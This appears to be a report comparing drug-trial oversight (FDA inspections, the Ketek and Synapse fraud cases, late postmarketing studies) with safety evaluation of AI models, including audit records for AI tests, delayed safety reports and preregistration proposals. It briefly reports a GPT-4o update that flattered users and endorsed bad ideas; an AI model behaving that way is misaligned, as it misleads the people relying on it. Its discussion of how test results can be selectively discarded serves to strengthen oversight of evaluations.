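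METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes one of the doubts about drug-trial committees, but it still depends on developers for access. Both reviews came out after the models were on sale, so they could influence the next release but not the one they examined. Outside experts were consulted at an earlier stage for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise its method for testing how dangerous the model could become with further training. It then published which recommendations it had followed and which it had rejected, whereas a drug company that overrules its monitoring committee seldom says so in public.

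Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026, as written, goes further. In some circumstances the company must appoint outside reviewers without major conflicts of interest, show them its risk report with few or no redactions, and let them criticise the report publicly. The company still picks the reviewers and makes the final decision, as a trial's sponsor does. The reviewers also start from the company's finished argument, whereas a monitoring committee gets the comparative data on a schedule from a statistician who ideally doesn't work for the sponsor.

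### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers test several checkpoints of a model before release. Anthropic, for instance, ran its dangerous capability evaluations on six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet before releasing it in February 2025. These tests resemble a monitoring committee's interim analyses, but the error to limit is wrongly concluding that a model is safe rather than wrongly concluding that a treatment works.

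Suppose five versions of a model are all dangerous, and a test detects the danger 80% of the time. A developer that tests one version has a 20% chance of missing it. If it tests all five and relies on the most reassuring result, the chance of a miss rises to 67%. If it acts on the most worrying result instead, the chance falls to 0.03%. Real versions of a model resemble one another, so the test would tend to make the same errors on them, and both figures would be closer to 20%.

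Acting on the highest score also produces more false alarms. If the test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, five independent tests will flag it at least once in 23% of cases. The developer would then have to run a larger test or add safeguards that the model didn't need. For a severe danger, that is usually better than missing a real problem, provided the developer would have accepted the follow-up test's result either way.

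## Inspections and penalties for unreliable trial data

Monitoring committees and blinded judges work from records that other people made. If a doctor invents a patient, a blinded judge will classify that patient's outcome as carefully as a real one. Regulators also depend on records that hospitals write and sponsors summarise, so they set rules for record-keeping, visit sites to check the records, and penalise falsification.

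### From the bedside to the database

Regulators call the rules for running clinical trials good clinical practice. The main international version is ICH E6, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. Its third version, E6(R3), became final in January 2025. The EU began applying it that July, and the FDA (2025) published it as guidance in September. The guidance doesn't bind American companies by itself, but US regulations impose many of the same requirements.

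The system depends on source documents, the first records of an observation, such as a hospital chart, a laboratory printout or a patient's diary. Staff copy the relevant facts onto the case report form, which goes to the sponsor. By comparing the two, an inspector can check whether the blood pressure in the sponsor's database is the one the nurse recorded, and whether the patient came to the clinic that day.

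In a computer system, an audit trail records who changed an entry, when, and the previous value. E6(R3) requires the original entry to be kept after any change or deletion, with a reason recorded where appropriate, according to *Final ICH E6(R3) Guideline on GCP released*. Sponsors must also plan how they will review audit trails, and must keep evidence that their systems work as intended.

The sponsor makes the first checks. It sends monitors, often from a contract research organisation, to compare case report forms with source documents. Its statisticians can also look for unusual patterns, such as a site where nobody has side effects. But the sponsor pays the monitors and decides what to do about their findings.

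### How the FDA inspects a trial site

The FDA usually chooses which trial sites to inspect after a company has applied to sell a drug. An application can involve hundreds of clinical investigators, the doctors who run the trial at each site. A software tool ranks them by 23 signs of risk, including the number of patients, the drug's apparent benefit, deaths and complaints. Reviewers then generally choose three to five to inspect, according to *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The FDA also receives 600 to 800 reports a year of possible violations, mostly from ethics boards, and sometimes inspects a site in response.

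Inspectors may come with or without notice. FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025) explains that the site must give them access to all relevant paper and electronic records, and to the computer systems that hold or process them. Inspectors read consent forms, compare patients' records with the data the company submitted, and check whether staff followed the protocol. They list any violations that may be significant on Form 483, and the site can reply.

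Reviewers at the FDA's drug centre then put the inspection into one of three classes. "No action indicated" means few or no problems, and "voluntary action indicated" means the site is left to correct problems itself. "Official action indicated" means problems serious enough for a warning letter or disqualification, which bars a doctor from receiving experimental drugs. The FDA's criminal investigators can take suspected fraud to federal prosecutors.

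The figures below come from FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* and cover studies of medical devices and other products as well as drugs.

| Inspected | No action | Voluntary action | Official action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical investigators | 484 | 110 | 15 | 609 |
| Sponsors and contract research organisations | 83 | 15 | 1 | 99 |
| Laboratories and clinics comparing generics with brands | 73 | 63 | 1 | 137 |
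| Ethics boards | 78 | 6 | 2 | 86 |

Only 2.5% of the inspections of clinical investigators ended in the most serious class, which calls for official action. For drug research as a whole, the share was 3% from 2012 to 2020. GAO found that reviewers downgraded nearly 60% of the inspections for which inspectors had recommended official action. Sometimes the site had since found a missing document. In other cases the protocol was too vague to establish a violation, for example because it said only that staff "may" give a test at a certain time. Four of the 15 inspectors GAO interviewed said that they get five days to write up a serious case instead of the usual 30, which also gives them a reason to recommend a milder class.

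Inspections affect decisions about drugs more often than they lead to punishment. Reviewers can leave out a suspect site's data and recalculate the result. They recommended a step of this kind or a request for more information for 21% of brand-name applications with inspections between 2015 and 2019.

### How few sites inspectors see

The FDA carried out 537 inspections of drug research in fiscal 2022, 45% fewer than at the 2017 peak (Government Executive, 2024). The pandemic and a shortage of inspectors explain most of the fall. Comparable categories in the 2024 figures add up to 663, a partial recovery from the peak of roughly 980, though the FDA counts the 2024 inspections by the date it classified them.

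These inspections reach a tiny share of trial sites. *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2007) estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of sites between 2000 and 2005. A later HHS report found that the FDA had inspected 1.2% of the sites behind applications approved in fiscal 2008. A current figure is hard to calculate because the agency has no complete list of sites.

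If one of a trial's 100 sites invented its data, inspectors who visit four sites at random have a 4% chance of reaching it. Choosing sites by risk improves those odds, especially when the fraud is big enough to make the site stand out.

### Ketek: invented patients and an uninformed committee

Ketek (telithromycin) was an antibiotic made by Aventis. In 2001 the FDA's outside advisers were concerned about possible liver damage and asked for safety data from many more patients. Aventis responded with Study 3014, which compared Ketek with an older antibiotic. It enrolled over 24,000 patients at 1,824 sites in less than four months, according to a letter to the FDA from the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee (2006). With about 12,000 patients on Ketek, the study could rule out a harm affecting one patient in 4,000 if it recorded no cases and the patients were real.

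Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Alabama, enrolled 407 patients in an Aventis trial, eight times the recommended maximum for a site. Aventis paid $400 for each, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ketek*. The FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2007) reports that the agency's criminal investigators gathered evidence that more than 200 of the patients had never taken part and that one did not exist. Kirkman-Campbell pleaded guilty to mail fraud and was sentenced to 57 months in prison.

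The sponsor's monitors had seen warning signs well before the FDA did. Ann Marie Cisneros, who worked for PPD, the contract research organisation that monitored the trial, visited the site in February 2002 and was worried enough to call the trial's ethics board, which did nothing. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008), the subcommittee's chairman listed other signs: the first 300 patients had no side effects, every patient took the medicine as directed, and the site enrolled many patients in a short time while it was closed for lunch. Aventis submitted the site's data anyway, but maintained that it had not known of the fraud.

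A routine FDA inspection in October 2002 exposed the problem, but the agency kept it from its advisers. By mid-November, reviewers had concluded they would have to exclude the site's data, and inspectors later found some of the same problems at the second-largest site. Six days before the advisers met in January 2003, a team leader asked how much to tell them. The office director replied that spending time on the subject would not be "productive". The advisers saw results that still included the suspect site's data. They voted 11 to 1 in favour of Ketek for pneumonia and sinusitis, and 8 to 4 for bronchitis. Many of them learned of the problems only in 2006.

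FDA officials later said they had kept quiet to protect the criminal investigation and had used the study only to look for evidence against the drug, according to Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence*. The first reason might justify withholding the doctor's name, but not presenting her data as sound. In an internal memo of 25 March 2004, quoted by Senator Grassley's office in *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, FDA staff reported "multiple instances of fraud" and said they could not vouch for the data from any site. The FDA approved Ketek a week later on other evidence. In 2007, after reports of liver failure, it withdrew approval for sinusitis and bronchitis.

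The FDA was slow to impose penalties. It began to disqualify Kirkman-Campbell in May 2006, two years after her sentencing, and was still offering her a hearing in December 2007. Congressional staff found that the agency took an average of 38 months after a conviction to begin debarment, which is a separate ban on providing services to companies that apply for drug approval.

Prosecutors declined to charge Aventis. They thought a conviction was unlikely because the FDA had not relied on the study and had approved the drug despite the investigation. By that reasoning, a company that submits bad data is harder to punish if the regulator catches the problem before relying on the data.

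### Synapse Labs: one laboratory, hundreds of medicines

A contract laboratory can do wider damage than a single doctor because it tests products for many companies. Synapse Labs, in Pune, India, ran bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic drug reaches the blood in the same amount and at the same speed as the original. These studies are small, usually involve healthy volunteers, and are often the main human evidence for a generic.

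An inspection of Synapse Labs found irregular study data and inadequate documentation and computer systems, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Synapse*. The EMA began a review in July 2023 at the request of Spain's regulator. *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs* reports that the review covered more than 400 medicines that Synapse had tested for companies in the EU. That December the EMA recommended suspending many of them, and it confirmed its advice in March 2024 after some of the companies asked it to look again. On 24 May the European Commission asked member states to carry out the suspensions, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission asks for authorisation of non-compliant generic medicines tested by Synapse*.

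The EMA could act because the companies lacked reliable evidence that these medicines worked. It did not have to prove that any of them failed to work. A company with sound data from elsewhere could keep its product on sale, and national regulators could delay a suspension for up to two years if patients had no good alternative.

US rules gave the FDA less power over such studies. In February 2024, GAO reported that most bioequivalence studies for generic drugs were exempt from the regulations that require researchers to follow the protocol and keep records. Inspectors who found protocol deviations or inadequate records usually could not cite them as violations, although the FDA could still refuse to rely on the study. The FDA had been planning to revise the rules since 2020 and had postponed its proposal five times.

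### What inspections miss

Journal readers seldom learn what inspectors found. Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, used FDA documents to identify 57 published trials in which inspectors had found significant violations at one or more sites. In 22 of the trials, the violations included false information. He reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2015 that only three of the 78 resulting articles mentioned the problems, and that no journal had later published a correction or retraction to address them. Seife could include only trials he could identify from heavily redacted files, so his sample may not be typical. Violations at one site don't necessarily overturn a large trial's conclusion, but readers can't judge how much the violations matter if they don't know about them.

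The HHS Office of Inspector General found that visits to verify data usually took place two to three years after the trials had ended, too late to protect the patients or repair the records. Many clinical investigators never run a second trial, so a ban on future research may have little effect on them.

Foreign sites are harder for the FDA to inspect. In recent applications for which GAO had data, about two-thirds of clinical investigators worked outside the United States, but 72% of the FDA's inspections of drug research since 2012 had been domestic. This gap is more serious because some foreign sites are large. *Investigation Finds Little Oversight of Foreign Clinical Trial Sites* in Psychiatric News gives an average of about 130 participants per site in Central and South America, compared with fewer than 40 in Western Europe. The FDA can request documents remotely, but some inspectors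 told GAO that the delay between the request and the response gives a site time to edit documents or create new ones.

Checking hospital records also won't reveal every kind of misconduct. The selective re-judging in the Tavneos trial happened at the company, after the hospitals had submitted their data, and a shareholder lawsuit revealed it.

### Records for an inspector of AI tests

The source documents in an AI evaluation are computer files. A developer can usually keep all of them at little cost, but can also alter or delete them more easily than a hospital can rewrite a signed chart. An inspector would need equivalents of several clinical trial records.

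| Trial record | Equivalent for an AI test | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Complete log of each attempt, with prompts, answers, tool use and errors | Whether the score matches what the model did |
| Drug batch number | Identifiers for the exact model, instructions, tools, tasks and grading code | Whether the developer tested the model it released |
| Enrolment and dropout records | List of every run started, with reasons for discarding any | Whether the developer left out unwelcome results |
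| Audit trail | Dated history of changes to scores | Whether anyone regraded answers after seeing the total |
| Count of doses supplied and returned | Records of computing time used | Whether any runs are missing from the list |

Records of discarded runs matter most where a developer can easily repeat a test. Suppose it runs a test five times, blames software faults for the two highest scores and reports the other three. Every log could be genuine and the result still misleading. The developer could publish a cryptographic hash of each log on the day of the run to show later that the log is unaltered. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file is edited. But a hash can't reveal a run whose log was never saved, so the inspector would also need the computing records, preferably from a system that the testing team doesn't control.

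To check the logs, the inspector would also need a plan that states how many attempts the model gets and when the developer may discard a run.

Some of the necessary software already exists. Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, saves a log of each run with its settings, the model's messages and the scores, though whoever ran the test can delete the file. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice are expected to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for ten years, but a description is closer to a study report than to source documents. No major developer or evaluator appears to have published a standard specifying which raw records it keeps, for how long, and who may change them.

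## Safety studies promised after approval

Inspectors can check only studies that a company has carried out. Regulators approve many drugs on condition that the company does more research later, and companies complete some of that research years late or not at all.

Regulators have good reasons to approve a drug before all its safety studies are done. Phase 3 trials are too small to reveal rare harms, and detecting a harm that affects one user in 10,000 could take about 30,000 patients. Companies also tend to wait for evidence from adults before studying a drug in children, and people with a fatal disease may die while a long trial runs.

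In 1992, after years of pressure from AIDS activists, the FDA created accelerated approval for serious diseases. It lets a company sell a drug that improves a surrogate, a measure such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better.

### Requirements and commitments

A postmarketing requirement is a study that a company must do by law, while a postmarketing commitment is one that the company has agreed to in writing but that no statute requires. The counts below are as of 30 September 2024 and come from FDA's latest annual *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, released in April 2026.

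| Type of study | Purpose | Open | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety study | Assess a known or suspected serious risk | 885 | 218 (25%) |
| Required study in children | Find out whether and how children can use the drug | 620 | 252 (41%) |
| Required confirmatory trial | Verify the benefit after accelerated approval | 113 | 19 (17%) |
| Required study of a drug approved on animal data | Test it in people if an emergency ever allows | 18 | 0 |
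| Voluntary commitment | Varies | 386 | 79 (20%) |

The FDA stresses that 1,147 of the 1,636 open requirements (70%) were on schedule. That count includes 616 studies that companies had not yet started, because the FDA treats a study as on schedule until its planned starting date has passed. The agency also never received 101 of the 750 annual status reports due from companies that year.

Companies have a better record with studies they volunteered for than with studies they were required to do. By September 2024 they had fulfilled 69 of the 100 voluntary commitments made in fiscal 2018, compared with 112 of the 316 requirements imposed that year. The requirements include many long studies in children, and companies may agree most readily to the easiest studies, so these figures don't show that a voluntary promise binds a company more tightly than a law.

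### Nine in ten completed, and hundreds late

Two accounts published in the summer and autumn of 2026 seem to contradict each other. RAPS's *Study* reports research in *JAMA Network Open* that found sponsors had completed 76 of 88 trials (86.4%) by the end of 2023. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026), an investigation for KFF Health News, found hundreds of studies behind schedule in FDA data.

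Much of the conflict arises because the two analyses counted different studies and measured different things. The *JAMA Network Open* study began with 370 drugs approved between 2016 and 2023, but its 88 trials belonged to only 59 of them. The FDA has imposed about 300 requirements a year since 2018, so these trials are a small selection. The study also measured whether trials were complete, so a trial that finished three years late would count as complete. Hilzenrath looked at whether studies were on time, and included those of medical devices.

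The four answers below show how much the choice of question matters. They all describe the same 316 studies, which the FDA required in fiscal 2018, as they stood in September 2024.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many had the company fulfilled? | 112 of 316 (35%) |
| How many had the FDA closed, including those it no longer required? | 176 of 316 (56%) |
| How many were behind schedule? | 75 of 316 (24%) |
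| How many of those still open were behind schedule? | 75 of 140 (54%) |

The FDA removes a study from its public database about a year after the study closes. The current version therefore includes the late studies from earlier years but few of the finished ones, as in the last row.

Measured delay depends as much on which deadline is used as on which studies are counted. For most requirements, the FDA measures delay against the original schedule, even if it has since agreed to give the company more time. Studies in children are an exception, because an extension replaces the original deadline. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) measured these studies against their original deadlines instead. Of 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies had finished 24.3% on time and had received extensions for 56.8%. The extensions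 averaged 2.9 years. Ten years after approval, companies should have finished 92.0% of the studies but had finished 59.5%.

Older studies are more likely to have been closed, because companies have had longer to finish them and the FDA has had longer to release companies from them. FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* covers studies that were open in September 2007. The FDA's drug centre had closed 98% of its 1,553 studies by the end of 2024, but 406 of them, about a quarter, closed because the FDA released the company from the obligation. The agency does this when a study is no longer feasible or useful, or when the company has withdrawn the drug.

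The FDA's records have sometimes been wrong. They initially listed 63% of that backlog as not yet started. According to the FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, an outside contractor reviewed the files and revised the figure to 14%. Companies had already submitted final reports for 36% of the backlog.

Researchers and the FDA had a similar argument a decade ago. RAPS reported that independent researchers found 54% of studies complete after five to six years, while FDA officials replied that 88% of requirements were on schedule. Both figures could be right, for the reasons above. The evidence suggests that companies finish most of these studies eventually but often miss the original date by years. Delaying a safety study is itself harmful, because patients keep taking the drug while the safety question is unanswered.

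Unfavorable findings also take longer to reach doctors. McGonigle and colleagues found that when a required study led to approval for children, the new information reached the drug's label an average of 5.7 years after the original approval. When the study found that the drug was unsafe or didn't help children, it took an average of 8.3 years. Sponsors in the *JAMA Network Open* sample published 94.4% of efficacy results but 75% of safety results.

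### Twenty-one patients in four years

Some FDA reviewers had opposed approving Tavneos, the vasculitis drug whose pivotal trial ChemoCentryx re-judged after unblinding, partly because the company had provided only "limited safety data". The agency approved the drug in October 2021 and required a further safety study of 300 patients to evaluate side effects including liver damage.

Hilzenrath reports that the study had enrolled 21 patients by autumn 2025. At that average pace, it would take more than 50 years to reach 300. Even if none of the 21 had suffered liver damage, the true risk could have been as high as 13%. With no cases among 300 patients, the true risk could have been at most about 1%.

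Meanwhile, doctors were reporting the liver injuries that the FDA later linked to the drug. Such reports can reveal a danger but are a poor guide to how common it is, because doctors report only some cases. The required study would have followed a known number of patients and counted the injuries among them.

The study may have started slowly because the disease is rare and patients who can get the drug on prescription have little reason to join a study. But by early 2026, more than ten times as many Americans were taking Tavneos as the study needed.

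### Makena: twelve years on the market

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one premature baby. The evidence came from a government-funded trial of 463 women, published in 2003. Among those who received the active ingredient, 36% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The trial was too small to show whether the babies were healthier, so the FDA treated the reduction in early deliveries as a stand-in for healthier babies and granted accelerated approval in February 2011.

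The manufacturer, KV Pharmaceutical, first priced Makena at $1,500 an injection. Pharmacies had been making the same substance to order for perhaps $15. After an outcry KV cut the price to $690.

The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, was already under way, because the FDA had insisted that recruitment begin before approval. It still took until 2018 to finish. American doctors now regarded the drug as standard treatment, so few American women would accept a one-in-three chance of getting placebo. About three-quarters of the 1,708 participants lived outside the United States.

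In March 2019 the company announced that the trial had failed. Of the women on Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. Between 5% and 6% of the babies in each group died or had serious complications.

The company argued that PROLONG had tested the wrong women. Premature birth was much less common among its participants than in the earlier trial, even on placebo, so perhaps the drug worked only in women at higher risk. This was reasonable, but FDA reviewers looked for a benefit in higher-risk groups within PROLONG and found none. In October 2019 the agency's advisers voted 9 to 7 to withdraw the drug. All seven dissenters wanted to keep it on sale while the company ran another trial, which would probably have had the same trouble recruiting.

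The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later. The company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. This time the advisers voted 14 to 1 against the drug. The new owner, Covis, then offered to withdraw it but wanted several months to phase it out. The FDA refused and ended the approval on 6 April 2023, four years after the company announced the failed trial.

### Why companies stop hurrying

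A company loses sales for every month its evidence is late before approval, but once the drug is approved, it can keep selling it whether or not the study is running, and the result may end those sales. Makena brought in about $387 million in 2017. If a confirmatory trial has a substantial chance of failing, each year of delay is worth a great deal to the company. A company with ordinary recruitment problems therefore has little reason to spend heavily on solving them, though this doesn't prove that any company has delayed deliberately.

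NPR reporters analyzed 30 years of data on accelerated approvals and found that companies had taken more than a year to start, or had not started, 42% of the confirmatory studies then outstanding, 50 in all (Michigan Public, 2022). Another part of the investigation cites an analysis by the discount website GoodRx, which found that drugs with accelerated approval had 26% more price increases over ten years than other medicines (Michigan Public, 2022).

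Penalties for late safety studies are separate from those for unreported results. The FDA can seek up to $250,000 per violation and, if the company persists, up to $10 million in one proceeding. A drug that sold as well as Makena would bring in $10 million in about ten days. In Undark's *Approve First, Ask Questions Later*, industry advisers said the agency had never fined a company or forced a drug off the market over an unfinished study. *FDA's Unimproved Enforcement of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* compared 2009–2010 with 2011–2014 and found no change in the agency's oversight.

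Withdrawal is a much stronger threat, but it hurts patients who depend on the drug, so regulators are reluctant to use it over a missed deadline. Even after deciding to withdraw a drug, a regulator has to give patients time to change treatment. Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)* announces that the drug will leave the Canadian market because of insufficient evidence, but existing patients can get it until 22 May 2027.

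### The 2022 reform

Congress tried to restore some of the FDA's leverage in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It must set conditions for the trial, such as enrolment targets and a completion date, by the date of approval, and companies must report progress about every six months. A company that doesn't pursue the trial with due diligence breaks the law.

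FDORA also replaced the formal hearing that had delayed Makena's withdrawal. The FDA must now explain its proposal, invite public comment, and give the company a meeting and a written appeal. If the company asks, the agency must usually also consult outside advisers.

Starting the confirmatory trial before approval does seem to help. FDA cancer specialists reported in 2022 that cancer drugs that lost their accelerated approval had been on the market for about four years if the confirmatory trial was already running at approval, and about seven if it wasn't. Companies may start trials early for the drugs that are easiest to study, so timing may not explain the whole gap. Makena's trial started before approval and still took nine years.

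The FDA has used both of the main new powers. In March 2024 it declined to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug, and its developer, Regeneron, said the only obstacle was enrolment in the confirmatory trials. A month earlier the agency had withdrawn its approval of Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, in its first use of the faster procedure. The process took seven months from proposal to decision, compared with 30 for Makena. Pepaxto was an easier case, because its maker had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021 and no American patients had to switch.

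Evidence that companies now finish more trials on time is harder to find. *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* (Dardouri and DiStefano) found 24 confirmatory requirements past their original due date in January 2026, 20 of them for cancer drugs. The median delay was 4.6 months, and seven were more than a year late. One of the overdue trials was for a lung cancer drug that some 34,000 to 36,000 Americans might be eligible to take. The FDA counted 19 late trials in September 2024, but the two counts can't be compared to judge progress because the FDA's includes trials that had missed an intermediate date. Many of the overdue trials may also be for drugs approved before the reform.

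FDORA's faster withdrawal applies only to accelerated approvals. Tavneos had an ordinary approval, so Amgen could still ask for the older kind of hearing.

### AI models released before their safety reports

AI developers sometimes release a model first and publish its safety report later. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers on 25 March 2025 and to everyone within days, but did not publish a model card, its version of a system card, until 16 April. The company said the release was "experimental" and that it had tested the model's safety internally. The label did little to limit risk, since anyone could use the model. Critics complained that the initial six-page card left out results from tests under Google's own safety framework. Google disclosed in a fuller report in June that the model had crossed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, though not the capability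 threshold itself.

Other developers have left similar gaps.

| Release in 2025 | Safety report | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research, 2 February | 25 February | It had tested the system before launch |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | 16 April | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 14 April | None | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4, 9 July | 20 August | An adviser said that xAI had run dangerous capability evaluations |

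These delays lasted weeks, while drug companies' delays last years, but a few weeks is a large part of the time before a newer model replaces the old one. Outsiders also can't tell from the explanations whether the test was finished and only the report was late, or the developer was still running the test. A drug regulator at least sees the completed trials before anyone can buy the drug.

A developer can also openly postpone part of the testing. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it applied the stronger safeguards anyway and said it would keep evaluating. The safeguards cost money and annoy some users, so the developer has a reason to finish the tests. A drug company with accelerated approval has less incentive, because it loses nothing while its confirmatory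 trial drags on.

Developers can withdraw a hosted model, which runs on their own computers, far faster than a regulator can remove a drug. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and three days later it began to reverse the update. The company admitted that some of its testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because other tests and users' ratings looked good.

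Users can still make it difficult to withdraw a model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, many users complained, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. A developer also loses revenue when it withdraws a popular model, so it may hesitate to do so over an ambiguous test result, as a drug company would.

Leaving safety tests until after release doesn't work for an open-weight model. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that it could not revoke access or add safeguards to copies that other people held. A worrying result after release can still inform the public and the design of the next model, but the developer can't recall the copies. Before it publishes the weights, the developer therefore has to finish any test that might change its decision to release them.

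## How an AI evaluation could be registered in advance

A safety test finished before release does little good if the developer can decide afterwards which score would have been alarming. In drug trials, a registered protocol limits that freedom, and several groups have described possible equivalents for AI tests.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls preregistration best practice. The guide is based on the work of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It defines preregistration as documenting, reviewing and approving experiments, and drafting the report of results, before starting work on the model. This definition is only a few lines in a glossary, so anyone who wanted to follow it would need fuller instructions.

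### PREP-Eval

PREP-Eval, a protocol by Carro and colleagues, gives the fullest instructions. It divides an evaluation into six phases. In phase 1, evaluators write down why they are testing the system and what would count as success. They then choose their methods and analysis (phase 2) and draw up a project plan (phase 3). At step 3.2, the last before data collection, they submit the plan to a repository that records the date. Phases 4 and 5 cover data collection and analysis. In phase 6, they draw their conclusions, and at step 6.4 they file a final report that explains any departures from the plan.

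Carro and colleagues expect such departures from the plan. A pilot run may show that the instructions confuse the model, or the data may break an assumption behind the planned statistics. They accept any change that the evaluators can explain, because the plan is meant to show readers which choices came before the data. But PREP-Eval also lets evaluators revise the analysis, and decide which data points to exclude, after first seeing the results. That may be acceptable for a customer-service bot, but in a dangerous capability evaluation it would let the developer remove the model's unwelcome successes and then document the removal correctly.

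Evaluators can publish the plan, keep it private, or share it only with a review board or another trusted body. In each case, they leave out sensitive details. Carro and colleagues see a particular advantage in publishing the plan, because outsiders may then ask for changes that would be hard to make if the evaluator had already run the test in secret.

PREP-Eval is open to all evaluators, including large developers, but Carro and colleagues think it is most valuable for small and medium-sized teams that are building new tools or adapting existing models and may have no procedures of their own. They doubt that it covers everything a large company does to test a frontier model. They also advise against using it for purely exploratory work, for routine tests with settled methods, or on very short timelines, and consider it less suitable for uplift studies. PREP-Eval gives no detailed guidance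 on how test results should affect the decision to release a model, so a frontier developer could follow every step without committing to act on a bad score. Carro and colleagues leave others to choose which institutions would run a registry, and they propose no penalties.

### Other proposals

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for published reports on benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria, and a reader gives the report a full point, half a point or nothing on each. One criterion covers which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. For full credit the developer must also state whether it set those ranges before or after the test, so a developer that admits to setting them afterwards can still get the point. Another criterion covers what evidence would disprove the report's conclusions, and whether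 the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

STREAM's sample text gives an example of a good entry. An imaginary developer has registered that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer can score well on STREAM with a badly flawed test if it discloses the flaws.

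*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database of published results for 5,816 models, based on a reporting framework drawn from 52 papers. One item in the framework is design preregistration, a verifiable, dated plan written before anyone builds the evaluation. The plan covers the evaluation's scope, its intended claims and how the evaluators will select tasks. PREP-Eval's plan comes later, when the tasks may already exist. The earlier date matters when testing for dangerous capabilities. Otherwise, a developer could build 200 tasks, try them on a current model, keep only the 100 that the model fails, and register those with a plan that looks sound.

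But evaluators may leave any part of an Evaluation Card blank, and blanks are likely to be common. In Reuel and colleagues' database, 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues also leave commitments made before a run to separate registries, which a card can link to.

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), by Patricia Paskov and others, is partly for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, who have testing duties under EU law. According to Carro and colleagues, whose team also includes Paskov, it recommends preregistration at the design stage as a gold standard but gives few details on how to do it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives more specific advice for randomised experiments. It recommends that researchers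 use an existing registry, such as the Open Science Framework or ClinicalTrials.gov, and publish the full protocol and analysis plan with a complete version history.

Two further proposals would change who has to register. *Reproducibility* (2025) suggests that AI journals and conferences require preregistration, as medical editors did in 2005. That could work for academics, but developers don't need a journal to publish a system card. In *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*, Hill proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov" for companies. They would have to register each new AI product or major update before release and assess its psychological, ethical and societal effects, perhaps through small pilots or simulations. A high-risk system could go on the market only if it met thresholds set in advance. Despite the name, this is closer to the FDA's approval process than to ClinicalTrials.gov, which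 has no power to keep a drug off the market.

Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* concerns research rather than release decisions. Researchers would file their protocols in a database linked to a journal, which would ideally guarantee publication whatever the results. Scher ends up doubting that the idea is worth the effort. Writing up failures takes time, qualified reviewers may have better things to do, and a failed experiment is poor evidence unless readers trust that whoever ran it was competent. Small grants for writing up negative results might achieve some of the benefit more cheaply.

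| Proposal | What evaluators register | When | With whom | If they break the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREP-Eval, from Carro and colleagues | Goals, methods, analysis and project plan | Before data collection | A dated repository, public or private | They explain the change in the final report |
| STREAM, from McCaslin and colleagues | Score ranges and what would disprove the conclusions | Ideally before the test | The public or a credible third party | No penalty beyond a possible lower score for reporting |
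| Evaluation Cards, from Reuel and colleagues | Scope, claims and selection of tasks | Before building the evaluation | A separate registry linked to the card | No penalty |
| Suggestions from RAND | The planned analysis | At the design stage | Few details | No penalty; the advice is voluntary |
| AI ClinicalTrials.gov, from Hill | New products and major updates, with their likely effects | Before release | A central registry | A high-risk system that misses its thresholds stays off the market |
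| Scher's database | Research protocols | Before the experiment | A database linked to a journal | No penalty proposed |

Only Hill's proposal would stop a release. The others depend on developers wanting to be trusted and on someone comparing the plan with the report. Medical journals often failed to make that comparison even when the plan was public.

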